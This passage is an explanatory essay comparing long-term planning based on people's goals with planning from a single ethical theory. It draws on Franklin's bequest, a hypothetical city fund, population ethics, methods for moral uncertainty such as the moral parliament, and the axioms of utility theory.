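# Long-term planning from people's actual goals, compared with planning from a single ethical theory

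## Two ways to decide what a long-term plan should aim at

Long-term planning means choosing what to do now for the sake of results decades or centuries later. It involves both forecasting and deciding which results would be worth having. The people who must decide disagree with one another, and most of them will have died by the time the results arrive.

Benjamin Franklin's will is a well-documented example. When he died in 1790, he left Boston and Philadelphia 1,000 pounds each in trust. According to Billy Penn (2023), a Philadelphia news site, none of the money could be spent for a hundred years, most of it had to stay in trust for two hundred, and then it had to be spent. Until then, the trustees were to lend it at low interest to young married tradesmen. The two cities read these instructions differently. DeLeon (1993), a newspaper columnist, reported that Philadelphia kept lending to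 individuals, mostly for home mortgages in the last fifty years, while Boston invested most of its money for growth. Boston finished with almost $5 million and Philadelphia with about $2.26 million. A historian who had studied both funds for years told DeLeon that Philadelphia had probably stayed closer to what Franklin wanted. Boston could answer that a larger fund does more for any purpose Franklin might have had.

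When the spending date arrived, Philadelphia's mayor suggested a big party with the entertainers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*, the city at first meant to spend its $520,000 share on promoting tourism, but after a public outcry a panel recommended training young people in trades and applied sciences instead. A court-appointed lawyer representing Benjamin Franklin's interests studied the two-hundred-year-old will and reached a similar view, which a judge adopted. By then the system of apprentices and trades that Franklin had known was long gone.

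Norway is having the same argument over far more money. Monocle's *The perils of prosperity* reports that after the September 2025 election, the country had a €1.7 trillion fund and a rule capping yearly spending at about 3 per cent of it (still more than €50 billion), while parties wanted to use the money for welfare, regional development, green energy or tax cuts. They also disagree about how the fund may earn its returns. In October 2026 a government commission recommended letting it invest again in large Western arms makers that Norway excludes for their part in producing nuclear weapons, and the Norwegian Red Cross condemned the idea, according to HotNews.ro's *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran*, which cites Reuters. Better forecasts might narrow some of these disputes, but Norwegians would still have to decide how to weigh a forest against tax cuts.

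### Starting from a theory, or starting from people

Suppose a city sets up a fund today for use in a hundred years, and someone has to write its charter. The writer could start with an ethical theory such as utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. The writer would predict the future each possible charter leads to, rank those futures by total well-being, and pick the charter that leads to the best one. Other theories would rank the futures by rights or equality instead, but the procedure would be the same. Single-theory planning means choosing a long-term plan in this way, by one ethical theory's ranking of futures.

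The writer could instead start with the beneficiaries, find out what they are trying to achieve, model their conflicts and how their aims are likely to change, and choose the charter that does best on that model. This is goal-based planning, and some policy analysts already do a version of it. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) treat disagreement about how to value outcomes as one source of "deep uncertainty", alongside disagreement about how the world works and about probabilities. They look for near-term strategies that perform reasonably well across a very large number of possible futures, scored by the various parties' values. In their test case, global sustainable development, they used four measures, including one of development in the rich North alone and a "green" one for the whole world.

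Planning from a single ethical theory can also depend on what people want. On one family of theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls preferentialism, the satisfaction of individual preferences is the only thing good in itself, so a planner who holds such a theory will also need surveys. The difference from goal-based planning is that the theory determines whose preferences count and how to weigh them, even if every beneficiary rejects it.

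In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) wanted to recommend policies for a world with machines far more capable than people, to readers of every moral and political outlook. They saw three ways to proceed. The first is to argue that a single normative standard is better than its rivals. The second is to assume a standard without argument and work out what follows, perhaps repeating the exercise for several standards. The third, which they chose, is to try to stay roughly neutral among many commonly held views and look for policy changes that people with many different outlooks would favour. They call this a "vector field" approach.

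Each choice has drawbacks for someone writing a charter. Arguing for utilitarianism means winning a dispute that philosophers have not settled. Assuming it shows only how to write the charter if total well-being is what counts, and repeating the exercise for four theories produces four such conditional answers but still no charter. Neutrality avoids both problems if the different outlooks have something in common. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this condition, writing that if every ideology led to its own unrelated conclusions, the analysis would shrink to a lookup table and one would be back to arguing for a theory or assuming one. A neutral planner must also decide whose views to include. Bostrom and colleagues use the views and interests found among influential actors, which leaves out people without influence and people not yet born unless somebody decides to include them. That is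 a moral decision, so goal-based planning involves ethics from the start, though much less than a complete ranking of futures does.

History gives some reason for caution about picking the ethical theory that seems best and planning from it. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) observes that every generation has had people who were confident they knew what a perfect society would look like, and that their descendants found the mistakes obvious. The essay recommends aiming for a waystation, a society well placed to find its way to a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. This is a stronger argument against planning for a specific ideal society than against planning from a single theory, since a utilitarian can be quite unsure what the best society looks like and keep options open for that reason. Aiming for a waystation also requires a standard for judging futures, because a society can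 only be on track for a "near-best future" if some futures are better than others.

The opposite worry is that people's actual goals may be bad. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive social dysfunction, and that negotiation among people with objectionable values can end up endorsing those values. It proposes a non-negotiable objective floor, which it admits would rule out a vast array of the preferences people really have. This argument is compelling for someone writing the fund's charter in a city where most residents want to exclude a despised minority. But somebody has to decide where the floor lies, and that requires at least part of an ethical theory, which goal-based planning was meant to avoid. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes a middle course that constrains the form a value can take,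 for instance by requiring a link to some real human practice or situation, and leaves the content to the people who hold it. Constraints on form probably can't exclude the cruel charter, since cruel values can also be linked to real practices.

### Preference, desire, goal, value

People use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably in everyday speech. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on fitting AI systems to human values, found that researchers do too. The differences between these terms affect what one writes into a plan that has to last a century.

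A preference is a comparison, as when Ana prefers a new tram line to a new car park. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a preference always belongs to someone, which separates it from the claim that trams are simply better.

A desire is a state of mind that typically moves a person to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will usually make some, and if she can't, she will feel the urge to and her thoughts will keep going back to it. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is just to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Critics reply that judging something good can also move a person to act, without any desire. A parent may drag herself to a school meeting that she thinks is worthwhile but does not want to attend at all. A planner who infers desires from behaviour would wrongly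 conclude that she wants to go.

A goal is a state of affairs that someone is inclined to plan and work for. For example, Ana's goal is a tram line to the hospital by 2040, and she spends her Tuesday evenings working toward it.

A value is a standard by which someone judges options, including their own desires. Ana judges transport schemes by whether old people can get about without a car, and by that standard she disapproves of her own wish for a bigger garage. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) uses a similar definition, taken from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental.

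The order matters because the items go out of date at different speeds. If trams are obsolete by 2090, Ana's preference and her goal will no longer help, but planners can still use her value to choose a good scheme from options she never heard of. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of values and reasons, so a list of preferences alone leaves out what one would need to extend it. In his will, Franklin asked for loans to married tradesmen under 26. Presumably his goal was to set up young craftsmen in business, and the value behind it was some ideal of useful independence. The judge who paid for vocational training dropped the stated preference and kept something like the goal. Values last longer, but they are also vaguer, and a charter that said only "promote useful independence" would have made it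 easier for the mayor to justify the party.

Two more concepts come from economics. A utility function represents someone's preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes, so that they prefer whichever option has the higher expected number (the average weighted by probability). If Ana gives the tram 10, a bus lane 5 and the car park 0, she is indifferent between a certain bus lane and a coin toss between the tram and the car park. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off by its own standards and none worse off. Moving the city's fund to an equally safe account that pays more interest would normally be a Pareto improvement. Bostrom and colleagues call an outcome inefficient when some other possible outcome is a Pareto improvement on it. They give wasted resources and missed chances to cooperate as examples.

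### Three groups and one fund

Now give the fund three groups of beneficiaries and three possible uses. The charter can commit the money to consumption (L), meaning a higher standard of living for the city's residents; to wild nature (N), meaning land bought and left alone; or to expansion into space (E). The households mainly want L, the conservationists N and the expansionists E. Their utilities, on a scale from 0 to 10, are these:

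| | L (consumption) | N (wild nature) | E (expansion into space) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Conservationists | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Expansionists | 3 | 0 | 10 |

Each row shows one group's attitude to risk as well as its ranking. The households' score of 6 for wild nature means that they are indifferent between getting N for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of L and a 40 per cent chance of E. The expansionists' score of 3 for consumption means that they are indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of E and a 70 per cent chance of N.

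Numbers in the same column can't be compared directly, because each row has its own scale. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to build such numbers from preferences. The result is an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, whose zero and unit are conventions. Doubling every number in the households' row would leave it describing the same preferences. The table therefore doesn't show that a household gains as much from L as a conservationist gains from N. That claim requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more than another loses, which has to come from outside the table.

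Since each group has a different favourite, no move from one use to another is a Pareto improvement. The groups might still share some deeper aim. Szostak, in *Setting Societal Goals*, argues that there is no point in devising strategies for the future before identifying goals with broad public appeal, and proposes a stable climate, cultural toleration and world peace among others. All three groups could accept those goals, and all would like the fund to grow. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* explains that such agreement may be limited because health, wealth and autonomy are useful for many final goals, so people can agree on them while wanting them for incompatible purposes. The three groups could cooperate as investors for ninety-nine years and still disagree about how to use the money when the fund pays out.

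Someone planning from an ethical theory would treat the table as evidence at most. A utilitarian would ask how much well-being each number represents, and would want rows for the animals on the bought land and for anyone who might live beyond Earth. Someone who thinks wild nature is valuable in itself could choose N without consulting the table.

### What a planner who starts from goals has to do

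Goal-based planning involves representing people's goals, learning them, deciding whether to correct them, and combining them. Planning a century ahead makes each of these tasks harder.

The table represents three groups' goals with nine numbers, which assumes that every group can compare every pair of uses, but people often can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who can't say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids or the extinction of the giant panda, and a conservationist asked to score a space programme may be in a similar position. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that the usual numerical representations treat preferences as static. Over a hundred years, both the groups and the uses they score will change. "Expansion into space" may mean something different at the payout than it does to the conservationists who give it a 4 today.

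Learning people's goals is hard even when they have written them down, as Boston and Philadelphia found. Behaviour is also ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that the same behaviour can fit both a person who pursues a goal imperfectly and one who perversely works against their own preferences, and that favouring the simpler explanation does not show which one it is. The fund faces a further difficulty because most of the people who will live with the outcome do not exist yet, so no one can observe their behaviour or ask them what they want.

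Suppose next that the households score expansion at 0 only because they believe it is impossible. Should the planner use the 0, or the score they would give if they knew better? Replacing what people want with what they would want under better conditions, such as full information, is called idealisation. If the planner leaves the goals alone, today's errors become part of the charter. But correcting them relies on today's idea of what counts as an error, which later generations may find strange.

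The last step is to combine the rows into one decision, by a vote, a sum or a bargain. People not yet born cannot take part, but some results will bind them. Economists and philosophers call it lock-in when later people cannot reverse an early decision. Lempert and colleagues say that the choices of people living in the future will unavoidably shape how things turn out, so they define the purpose of long-term policy analysis as choosing near-term actions that shape the options available to future generations. Philadelphia did something like this on a small scale when a 1993 settlement set up a committee to meet every decade or so and ask whether the fund still serves Franklin's intentions. This works as long as there is money left to redirect. The committee cannot recover the households' share once it has been spent on consumption, or bring back a species that has died out on land the fund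 didn't buy.

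## Planning from a single ethical theory

Suppose a utilitarian trustee offers to write the city fund's charter without using the three groups' table at all. She could defend this with an argument that has three premises:

1. One ethical theory has better support than its rivals.
2. That theory ranks long-run futures finely enough to choose between real plans.
3. Planners may act on the ranking even though many of the people affected reject the theory.

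Each premise can be false even if the others are true. She might be right about utilitarianism and still get no usable answer about the fund, or she might get a clear answer but have no right to impose it.

### Why not just ask people?

The trustee can point to what people have wanted in the past. In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill observe that since the agricultural revolution most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment. These practices came from prevailing moral beliefs rather than from scarcity, and often even their victims did not see them as obviously wrong. A planner who gave the majority what it wanted would have planned to continue them.

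Defenders of goal-based planning can reply that slaves had goals too, and that a planner whose model included their goals would have found a strong case against slavery without an ethical theory. I think this reply works for many historical wrongs, since the planner's mistake would have been to leave people out. It works less well where the victims had come to accept their position, and even less well for animals.

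According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, tens of billions of animals live in misery every year, and the suffering from animal farming may cancel most or all of the gains in human well-being. Suppose the fund's trustees could supply the households with cheaper factory-farmed meat without making the conservationists or the expansionists worse off. This would be a Pareto improvement among the three groups, so the trustees would approve it under almost any method of combining the groups' goals. The table has no row for the hens. Someone could add one, since a hen clearly tries to get away from some things, but the three groups' goals need not give the trustees a reason to add it or a way to decide its weight. Utilitarianism does give a reason, because it counts suffering no matter who feels it. People who are not yet born can't speak for themselves either, but the trustees can at least expect them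 to exist later and object.

A theory also offers determinate answers. The three groups' scores have no common scale, but a utilitarian can say what one should measure, even if measuring it is hard. (One well-known argument for utilitarianism, John Harsanyi's theorem, tries to get there from people's own utilities, so it belongs with the methods for combining goals.)

### No easy eutopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a rich and free society might achieve only a small part of what was possible. They describe a future they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion happy people live as they please, bargaining has replaced war, and animals suffer very little. If they are right that even this future might fall far short, the choice of ethical theory may matter however rich and free society becomes.

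They make that claim precise with a scale on which extinction has a value of 0 and a "best feasible future", at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. They call a future mostly great if it scores above 0.5 and a eutopia if it scores above 0.9. "No easy eutopia" is the view that only a narrow range of futures is even mostly great, so a society is unlikely to end up in one unless people deliberately aim for it.

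Moorhouse and MacAskill's simplest argument treats value as a product of several factors. They score a future from 0 to 1 on happiness, freedom, diversity, population size and the treatment of animals, and multiply the scores. Five scores of 0.9 give 0.59. If one of them drops to 0.1, the average only falls to 0.74, but the product falls to 0.066. They also calculate that if all five scores are random, the expected value is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile then scores 0.034 and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48, so a future in the top quarter can have only 7 per cent of the value of an exceptional one.

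Much of this result comes from multiplying the factors. If they are added instead, a future with one serious flaw keeps most of its value. Multiplying makes sense for the number of lives and how good each life is, at least for a total utilitarian. It makes less sense for something like art, since a world without art could be worse without being nearly worthless. The random scores are also independent, which is probably too pessimistic. A society that thinks carefully about animals will probably think carefully about prisons too, and the expected product is higher when good scores tend to occur together.

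They have a second argument that doesn't rely on multiplying. If value grows in proportion to resources, as it roughly does for total utilitarians, then a wonderful civilisation that stays in the Milky Way achieves only about one 20-billionth of what it could, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Putting an upper limit on value may not help if good and bad things count separately, each with its own limit, because one part in 10²² of bad things can then be enough to stop a future from being mostly great. The views that make eutopia easy to reach subtract the bad from the good first, and then put a low limit on the difference humanity can make. On those views, adding one pleasant solar system to a million galaxies of exactly balanced good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a eutopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that hard to believe, and so do I, though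 it is not obviously stranger than caring about one part in 10²² of bad things.

If the target is narrow, people who each pursue their own goals will probably miss it unless reflection or bargaining leads them there, which is a reason to aim for it directly. But a planner with the wrong theory will miss it too, and may use up all the resources in doing so. The argument therefore makes it much more important to get premise 1 right, but it doesn't help identify the right theory.

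### Does the theory rank futures finely enough?

This example compares two possible futures under three versions of the idea that more well-being is better. A welfare of 0 means a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

| | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Welfare of each person | 90 | 1 |
| Total welfare | 900 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Average welfare | 90 | 1 |
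| Total above a critical level of 5 | 850 billion | −4,000 billion |

B is better on the total view, but A is far better on the average view. The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, here 5, from each person's welfare before adding up, and A is better on that view too. The introductory article *Population Ethics* describes variable-value theories as close to the total view for small populations and close to the average view for large ones, so a planner who holds one has to decide what counts as a large population.

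A critical level far below 5 can change the answer. B is still slightly ahead at 0.1, but A is ahead at 0.11. So a planner who is certain that welfare should be added up, and certain of every number in the first two rows, can still reverse her verdict about a thousand billion people by changing the critical level by 0.01. I don't know how anyone would measure the critical level that accurately.

She can't avoid the problem by choosing a different version, because each has drawbacks. The philosopher Thornley, who works on these theories, explains that the total view implies that adding lives barely worth living improves a population, and that subtracting a constant avoids this but conflicts with other appealing intuitions. In the table, for example, a critical level of 5 makes B much worse than an empty world, even though everyone in B has a life worth living. In *Population axiology*, a survey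 of the field, Greaves (2017) reports that every existing theory faces serious objections, and that for various lists of attractive conditions, one can prove that no theory meets them all. Choosing a theory therefore means choosing which intuition to give up. This is also a problem for premise 1, because it is hard to say that one theory has the best support when people disagree about which intuition matters least.

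The three views conflict only when planners can choose how many people there will be, so for most of history their differences would not have mattered to a city council. If the population stays at 10 billion whatever anyone does, raising everyone's welfare from 80 to 90 is an improvement under all three views.

Hedonists say that only conscious experience makes a life go well. Objective-list theorists add things like knowledge and friendship, and preferentialists count only satisfied preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these theories give much the same advice today, because money, education and health are useful according to all of them. A hedonist might score a clinic at 8 and a stadium at 4, and an objective-list theorist might score them at 7 and 4, so it hardly matters which of them decides what to fund. But small differences between the theories grow into large ones as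 planners get better at producing exactly what each theory values. If a later civilisation can design minds from scratch, a hedonist might score a galaxy of blissful machines with no friends and no projects at 100 and a galaxy of rich human-like lives at 10, while an objective-list theorist might score them at 1 and 100. Choosing the wrong theory would then lose at least 90 per cent of the value.

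### May planners act on a theory that others reject?

Suppose the trustee is confident that spending the fund on space expansion is best. The households gave that use a 0, and some political philosophers, called public reason liberals, think that settles the matter. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) explains their view that a government may enforce a law only when it can justify the law to all reasonable people. Plenty of reasonable people reject total utilitarianism, so on this view the trustee couldn't use it to bind the city even if it were true.

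Barrett and Schmidt defend a weaker view. They argue that uncertainty about morality gives governments a reason to seek this kind of justification, but that high moral stakes can override that reason. This exception makes sense for abolishing slavery against slaveholders' wishes, but in long-term planning it could apply every time. A trustee who thinks 20 billion galaxies are within reach will always find the stakes high enough, and the people who most need protection from her theory will get none. If there is an override, someone other than the planner should probably judge when it applies.

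Political philosophers have argued for two decades about the value of "ideal theory", which describes a perfectly just society. In *Ideal Theory for a Political World*, Schmidtz (2016) objects to philosophers who call communism a beautiful theory that merely fails in practice. He regards the collapse of communist governments in 1989 as evidence against the ideal itself, though he admits it was not a clean test. He also discusses the Carens Market, an imaginary economy in which taxes leave everyone with the same income and everyone still works as hard as they can. David Estlund, whom Schmidtz is answering, says that people's refusal to work hard under this system would not refute the claim that they should. Schmidtz agrees that a person's own laziness doesn't change what that person ought to do, but he treats other people's behaviour differently because no one can choose it for them. Similarly,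 a chess move that loses to an obvious reply isn't ideal, even if it would work well against a cooperative opponent.

Schmidtz concludes that choosing an institution means choosing the compliance problem that comes with it. The founder of a hundred-year charter, for example, picks the first trustees at most. Franklin's executors could not have stopped a later mayor from proposing to spend Franklin's bequest on a party. A charter is therefore a bad one if it does well only when five generations of trustees share the founder's theory.

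A careful utilitarian can accept all of this, because her task was always to rank the futures each charter would actually lead to, including the trustees' disobedience. But to predict what the trustees will do, she needs a model of what they want, so she has to do a good deal of goal-based planning to apply her theory.

Amartya Sen criticized ideal theory on different grounds. According to Jubb (2016), in *Norms, Evaluations, and Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, Sen argued in 2006 that a full account of perfect justice is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with existing injustices. We can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing which mountain is the highest, and we can tell that ending a famine makes a country more just without describing a perfectly just one. This counts against a charter that aims at a blueprint for a perfect society, but much less against a utilitarian,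 who compares futures two at a time and never needs to know the best one. Still, Sen's point weakens the case for a complete theory. If incomplete rankings are enough to identify urgent improvements, people who disagree about A and B may not need to settle that dispute before they build a clinic.

Defenders of ideals argue that long-term planners need to know what the best society would look like, because making the easiest improvements first may lead to a society that is hard to improve further but still far from the best. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, takes this argument seriously but thinks planners can't see far enough ahead for an ideal to help. Nobody can reliably predict how unfamiliar institutions would work, and by the time a society got close to its ideal, its idea of the ideal would have changed. Barrett prefers reforms that make a society better at learning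 and correcting itself. For the fund, that might mean a charter that requires regular reviews instead of setting a final purpose. Most single-theory planners could agree to such a charter, each for their own reasons.

Jubb gives the critics a different reply, arguing that Sen and others treat politics as a means of producing better states of affairs, whereas John Rawls's kind of ideal theory describes rules for how people and institutions must treat one another. If Jubb is right, some of the most important ethical theories don't fit premise 2. A theory might require the trustees to keep the founder's promises and forbid them to bind later residents without giving them a say, but not rank A against B. It would narrow the list of permissible charters, and someone else would have to choose among them.

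### Weighing several theories at once

A theorist may give up on certainty without going back to the residents. She can spread her confidence over several theories and take all of them into account. Harman (2015) argues against this in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, holding that if an act is morally required, you should do it whatever your doubts. That may be true, but it doesn't help a trustee find out what is required.

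In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) compare the main methods using an example in which Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams, or lentil curry. She has a credence (degree of belief) of 40 per cent in a theory on which only human welfare counts, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30 per cent credence in a theory on which pigs count but clams don't, which favours the linguine, and 10 per cent in one on which all animals count, which favours the curry. The remaining 20 per cent is in a rule against ever eating pork. Kira orders the pie if she follows the theory she finds most credible, and the linguine if she picks the option most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Neither method accounts for how much is at stake. On the human-centred theory, she would lose only a little pleasure by skipping the pie, while on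 the others, ordering it is seriously wrong.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness is meant to fix this. For each option, the planner multiplies how good it is according to each theory by her credence in that theory, then adds up the results. Kira would probably end up with the curry. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) is a book-length defence of this method.

The numbers have to be on a common scale, and a lot depends on how the planner chooses it. In the example of A and B, the planner might assume that the average and total views agree about the value of raising 10 billion people's welfare by one point. One point of average welfare is then worth 10 billion points of total welfare, so A is better on the average view by 89 points, or 890 billion on the common scale. If B is made a hundred times larger, with 100,000 billion people at welfare 1, A's advantage on the average view does not change, but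 B is better on the total view by 99,100 billion. Someone with 99 per cent credence in the average view and 1 per cent in the total view should therefore choose B, because 1 per cent of 99,100 billion is 991 billion and 99 per cent of 890 billion is 881 billion.

On the critical-level view, the enlarged B is worse than A by 400,850 billion. If the planner moves a tenth of a percentage point of credence from the average view to the critical-level view, A ranks higher again. Two theories that she barely believes now determine the ranking, even though she is still almost 99 per cent confident in the average view. This is an instance of a general result in Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*: as the number of lives at stake grows, the method pushes planners towards the options that rank highest on the total and critical-level views, even when the planners have low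 credence in those views.

Changing the scale used to compare theories can change which option wins. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, with a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, to a bold one with a 70 per cent chance of eutopia and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. They split their credence equally among three utilitarian views and vary only the scale. If the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same size on all three views, the cautious option wins easily and the bold one is far worse than extinction. If each view's values have the same statistical spread, the two options come out nearly level. If the views are matched in pairs, using cases on which two views seem to agree, the bold option wins by a wide margin.

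The moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom suggested and developed with Toby Ord, avoids the common scale. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the planner's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should believe a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the planner actually chooses the option with the most votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to make offers to a small minority. A theory doesn't get more seats for assigning higher stakes to a decision, so the 1 per cent view can no longer override the others.

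Delegates may also propose new options. In the original case, one of them could propose a population of 20 billion at welfare 89, if that is feasible. Average welfare would be one point lower than in A, but total welfare would rise to 1,780 billion, far above both A and B, and the total above a critical level of 5 would nearly double to 1,680 billion. All the delegates should be fairly happy with this option.

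Bargains like this won't always exist, and the parliament has other faults. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson shows that several methods that don't compare value across theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory the planner believes. Newberry and Ord admit that the parliament has the same kind of problem when decisions are made one at a time. Making every decision at once would avoid the problem, but nobody could work out the result.

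### The theories become the voters

Suppose the city's trustee takes three theories seriously. The first is based on the welfare of people living now and ranks the uses of the fund L, N, E. The second is based on the value of nature for its own sake and ranks them N, E, L. The third is based on the size of the far future and ranks them E, L, N. These rankings match those of the households, the conservationists and the expansionists. If she gives each theory a third of her credence, two thirds of the delegates prefer consumption to wild nature, two thirds prefer wild nature to expansion, and two thirds prefer expansion to consumption, so whatever the parliament chooses, a majority would prefer another option.

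With credences of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the majorities still form a cycle. Following her favourite theory means choosing consumption. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill describes the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for each option below it in a theory's ranking and weights the points by credence. Wild nature then wins with 1.10 points, ahead of consumption with 1.05 and expansion with 0.85. Newberry and Ord show that the other methods are voting rules too. Following one's favourite theory gives the largest party absolute power, and maximising expected choiceworthiness is a vote in which each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins. They concede that specifying the parliament fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

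Unlike a parliament of residents, a parliament of theories can give hens delegates, through the theories that count their interests. The planner allots each theory seats by judging the strength of its arguments, however few people believe it. But planners can judge differently, so three trustees with different credences in the theories would convene three different parliaments, and the city would still need a way to combine their decisions.

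## How a person's goals can be represented

Goal-based planning starts from a record of what people want, and the form of that record limits what planners can do with it. Even one person's goals are hard to write down. Hanna, a seventy-year-old farmer, wants to stay on her land and wants her four grandchildren to prosper. She also promised her late father never to sell the farm outside the family. If she keeps farming, the grandchildren will get almost nothing while she lives. A developer has offered her £900,000, enough to help each grandchild buy a home. Her brother can pay only a third of that, but would let her stay in the farmhouse while he runs the fields.

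### Rankings and utility functions

Suppose Hanna would most like to keep the farm, would next prefer to sell it to her brother, and would least like to sell it to the developer. A ranking records only this order. It is easy to collect, and many voting rules need nothing more. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that any numbers in the right order represent a ranking equally well, so planners can't use them to judge risks. Suppose trying to keep the farm carries an even chance of bankruptcy, after which Hanna would have to sell to the developer anyway. If the planners number her options 3, 2 and 1, this gamble averages 2, the same as selling to her brother. If they use 100, 2 and 1, which fit her ranking just as well, the gamble averages 50.5 and looks far better than selling to her brother.

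A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, like each row of the three groups' table, adds the missing information. If Hanna is indifferent between selling to her brother and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of keeping the farm and a 30 per cent chance of selling to the developer, her scores are 10, 7 and 0. She should then sell to her brother, because an even chance of bankruptcy brings the value of farming on down to 5. Numbers like these exist if and only if a person's preferences satisfy four axioms:

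1. Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for her as B.
4. Independence: if she likes A at least as much as B, she still does when each is only one possible prize in a gamble and the rest of the gamble is the same.

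The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. If Hanna preferred her brother's offer to keeping the farm, the developer's offer to her brother's, and keeping the farm to the developer's offer, she could start out planning to keep the farm, switch to her brother's offer, and then switch to the developer's. She would then pay a small fee to go back to keeping the farm, which would leave her with her original plan and less money.

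Hanna's promise may violate the continuity axiom. If she would not accept even a tiny chance of breaking it for a slightly better harvest, no finite score can represent how bad breaking it would be. Defenders of the axiom reply that many people would deny that they would ever risk their lives for $10, yet would cross a street to pick up a $10 note. Hanna similarly risks breaking her promise every year, because a bad season could force her to sell. If the promise had absolute priority, she would have to choose whichever plan made a forced sale least likely, however much worse off it left her grandchildren.

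People often violate independence in a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. They first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and many take the second. The only difference between the two problems is that both options in the first include the same 66 per cent chance of $2,400, which independence requires people to ignore. A farmer might likewise refuse an extra 1 per cent risk of losing a secure farm but accept it for a farm that will probably fail anyway. Counting regret as part of the outcome can make such choices consistent with the axiom, but with enough changes like this, any behaviour fits the theory.

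People's choices fit the axioms only roughly. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, studied 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets with partly unknown odds. Only 20 made choices that fit some utility function perfectly, and nobody's choices fit expected utility perfectly. About 29 per cent came close, meaning that shrinking their budgets by less than a tenth would remove the inconsistencies.

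Hanna's promise fits into a utility function only if the outcomes include the past. Suppose her brother buys the farm and sells it to the developer a year later. The same houses get built as if she had sold to the developer herself, but she has not broken her word. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that, for this reason, the reward functions common in machine learning, which add up a score for each moment, can't easily represent promises. A utility function over whole histories can represent them, but such functions are so flexible that they may explain nothing. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other fits perfectly but doesn't help predict what they will buy tomorrow.

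### When neither option is better

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation, and the economist Robert Aumann later found it hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality, according to McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*.

Suppose that Hanna, after more thought, can't say whether keeping the farm is better or worse than selling to the developer. We can test whether she is indifferent by having the developer add £1,000 to the offer. If she were indifferent, she would now sell, because any bonus breaks a tie. But Hanna likes the new offer better than the old one and still can't decide whether to sell. So neither of the original options was better, and they weren't equally good either. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, and Ruth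 Chang named this reasoning the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's version, in which someone has to choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career would not settle the matter.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) stresses that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between objectives. Hanna would turn down an offer equal to the price of a used tractor without hesitation, and she might well accept ten million pounds. The difficulty arises with offers between those amounts.

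An incomplete ordering can represent her position, since it simply leaves out the comparisons that she can't make. A set of utility functions represents it with numbers. Hanna likes x at least as much as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set. If the functions disagree, she has no preference. Two functions are enough here:

| | Function that favours the land | Function that favours the grandchildren |
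|---|---|---|
| Keep farming | 10 | 3 |
| Sell to the developer | 4 | 9 |
| Sell to the developer for £1,000 more | 4.1 | 9.1 |
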